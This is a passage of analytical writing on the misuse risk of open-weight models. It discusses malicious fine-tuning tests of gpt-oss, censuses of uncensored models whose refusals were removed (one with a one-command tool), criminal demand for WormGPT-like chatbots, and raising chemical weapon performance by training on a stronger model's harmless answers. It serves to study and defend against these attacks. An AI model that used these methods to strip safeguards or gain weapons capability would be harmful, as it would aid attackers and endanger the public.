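OpenAI judged that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk. Even after malicious fine-tuning, the model was generally less capable than o3, which was below the "High" level. On most of the biology tests, at least one open-weight model that attackers could already download also scored about as well as the released gpt-oss did without browsing.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst. The omission makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Suppose the tuned gpt-oss scores G and the best untuned rival scores R. If better methods would add g to gpt-oss's score, and fine-tuning would add r to the rival's, the true gap is

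(G + g) − (R + r) = (G − R) + (g − r).

The measured gap, G − R, is too small only if g is larger than r. That seems unlikely for attackers in 2025, because OpenAI had already put a lot of effort into tuning gpt-oss and none into tuning the rivals. If anything, the test probably overstated the gap.

The absolute danger rises with g whatever happens to the rivals. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they may have fallen short of the model's maximum ability. Their training sets were small and left out some skills, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and they didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had to stop testing at some point, whereas attackers can keep the weights indefinitely and apply methods that didn't exist in 2025.

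Judging each release against existing models can also let total risk grow. If each new model scores 3 points above the best one available, and developers consider that a small increase, ten releases will raise the highest score by 30 points without any developer reporting a large increase. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

To check OpenAI's forecast directly, someone would have to fine-tune gpt-oss with current methods and repeat the biology and hacking tests. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month of the larger version from Hugging Face, but they don't say what people do with it, so the model's popularity can't substitute for those tests.

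### Release tests in 2026

Casper and colleagues reviewed ten widely downloaded language models released from January to October 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a reported tampering test, though other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

The AI company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. "Limited" means that the model does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. Like OpenAI's main argument for gpt-oss, the rating is relative to other models, so more dangerous models will qualify for it as comparable models improve.

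Reflection also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures don't predict how a copy will behave once someone has removed its refusals. That behaviour depends more on what the model learned in its original training. Reflection removed explicit content and sensitive personal data from the data for that training, and says it will add filters for individual harms.

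The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access, including through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives a developer some evidence from real use while it can still decide not to publish the weights. That evidence can't show what people will do once they have the weights, because API users can't freely modify the model.

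### A census of uncensored models

An uncensored model, in the strict sense, is one whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. In September 2026, the AI security company 10a Labs published a census of these models, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. The researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale words and went through the pages of 15 prolific producers, finding 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 classified 3,471 of them as original uncensored models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, most of which were compressed to run on ordinary computers.

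Few of these models resemble the product of a million-dollar attack. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops. Removing refusals took some knowledge of how models work internally until late 2025, when a free tool reduced it to a single command. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before the tool came out and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

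The researchers also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models. General chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. The researchers say the malicious cybersecurity applications get their harmful features from prompts, tools and interface design, without further changes to the model.

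OpenAI's test therefore included the attack that turned out to be common, removing refusals, but the census found no clear equivalent of the test's specialist training. This doesn't show that specialist training is rare, because a government or criminal group that trained a model to help with weapons or hacking would have little reason to post it on Hugging Face.

The census figures are also uncertain, because nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand and 10a Labs did not measure how often they were wrong. If GPT-5 mislabelled 10% of the malicious applications as ambiguous and 10% of the ambiguous ones as malicious, the true malicious share would be about 19%. Errors in finding the applications could be larger. The GitHub search began with 44,705 candidates, so wrongly accepting 1% of the unrelated ones would add about 430 false applications to the total. The census could also undercount applications,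 because it leaves out private projects and other hosting sites, and GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per search.

Ease of use seems to determine which models people build on. The number of new applications began rising in mid-2025, months before the surge in uncensored models. The rise coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. This suggests that a large model such as Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, may attract fewer casual misusers than a small one. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups that can afford to run them.

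### Downloads, criminal interest and proven harm

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. A model is probably uncensored if it descends from an uncensored one or if its makers trained it on a dataset full of harmful answers. The researchers mapped these links among 17,104 models and trained a program to label the models whose descriptions were incomplete.

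To check the labels, the researchers sent 55 harmful prompts to 84 models that their program had labelled uncensored. These models answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. They concluded that all 84 labels were correct. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 84 random models would be consistent with errors in up to about 3.6% of the full set. The sample also wasn't entirely random, because many of the 84 were chosen as relatives of others.

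The study's definition is broader than the 10a Labs census's because it includes any model without proper safeguards, whether or not someone removed them, and this greatly affects the download figures. The 11,598 models had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each. But three ordinary versions of Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral AI, account for 42.5 million of those downloads, and the ten most popular models account for nearly half. About 92% of the models had no more than 10,000 downloads. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their safeguards removed, and an even poorer measure of crime.

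Lin and colleagues also found 52 web applications and 229 GitHub projects that ran on uncensored models and offered services such as erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and malicious code. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings related to uncensored models. Some experienced members gave newcomers detailed instructions for building substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals. This is good evidence of criminal interest, but advertisements and instructions don't show that anyone carried out an attack, or that a model made one easier.

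WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model that Lin and colleagues count as uncensored in its original form. A test of how well safeguards resist tampering would have been irrelevant, because GPT-J had few safeguards to remove.

The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues cite several studies showing that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These images are harmful in themselves, so investigators don't need to establish whether a model's advice would have worked. Casper and colleagues found no reports of tampering tests in the documentation they reviewed for image and video generators. The most thorough release test covered biology and hacking.

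### Help from a stronger model's harmless answers

Even a thorough test of an open-weight model can miss what it could gain from other models. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, fine-tuned open-weight models on harmless answers from a stronger closed model. The tuned models then did better on eight tasks related to chemical weapons, although their new training data contained no weapons information. The researchers measured the gain as

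share of gap recovered = (tuned score − original score) / (stronger model's score − original score).

After training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8% of the gap between itself and an unrestricted version of Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 8B closed 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little or made the models worse, so the gain depended on the stronger model.

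When the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, it recovered 71.1% of the same gap to Sonnet. A test at the time of release could not have included this better source of training data, which became available only later. An open model can therefore become more dangerous over time even if its original weights stay the same and nobody discovers a new way to attack them.

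Testing only the closed model would also miss the problem, because that model never gives a harmful answer. Its refusals still help somewhat. In one comparison, training on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless ones. But switching to the newer source gave a larger improvement than that.

The percentages are approximate. A language model scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and its preferences matched those of human experts 88% of the time. When the researchers added mistakes to good answers, the scoring caught only about half of the mistakes. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore show that the answers improved, but not that anyone could follow them successfully.

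OpenAI's test of gpt-oss partly covered this kind of help from other models. The researchers used o3 to write some of the biology exercises and used an internal model's puzzle solutions in one of the hacking experiments. Both models date from 2025, so the test doesn't show how much gpt-oss could gain from stronger models released since.

### What release tests should include

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers can undo an open-weight model's safety training, delete code that blocks harmful uses, or fine-tune the model to perform better at a harmful task. They may also study it to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Testers working from this list before a release would assume that all removable safeguards are gone. They would then measure the model's abilities before and after specialist training, and try any successful attacks on the developer's closed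 models.

Casper and colleagues want tests to go beyond fine-tuning. Besides the tampering attacks that Che and colleagues tried, people merge models, compress them and train new models on the models' answers, and any of these can weaken safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that testers can measure the resources an attack takes by training steps, computing time, human effort or other measures, which makes results hard to compare. They also want testing methods that take fewer resources and would work on thousands of modified models, since testing only the original leaves out most of what people download.

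Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also recommend giving auditors full access to the weights, comparing the model with existing tools and closed models, and testing again whenever developers materially change the training, the tools the model can use, or the form of release. Like OpenAI's researchers, they worry that small increases in risk could add up over successive releases, and want developers to review their limits periodically.

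Their framework also distinguishes four groups of people who might misuse a model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources similar to an AI company's. A skilled group can remove the safeguards once and share the result with everyone else, which is how the uncensored models on Hugging Face spread. Testing only a million-dollar attack would show how dangerous a model could become, but not how soon or how widely. To learn that, a developer would also need to try the free tools hobbyists use and check whether the resulting model runs on an ordinary computer.

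There is no standard procedure for choosing among these attacks. Casper and colleagues point out that testing every combination of method and settings would take too much computation, and that researchers don't yet know which attacks a developer can safely skip.
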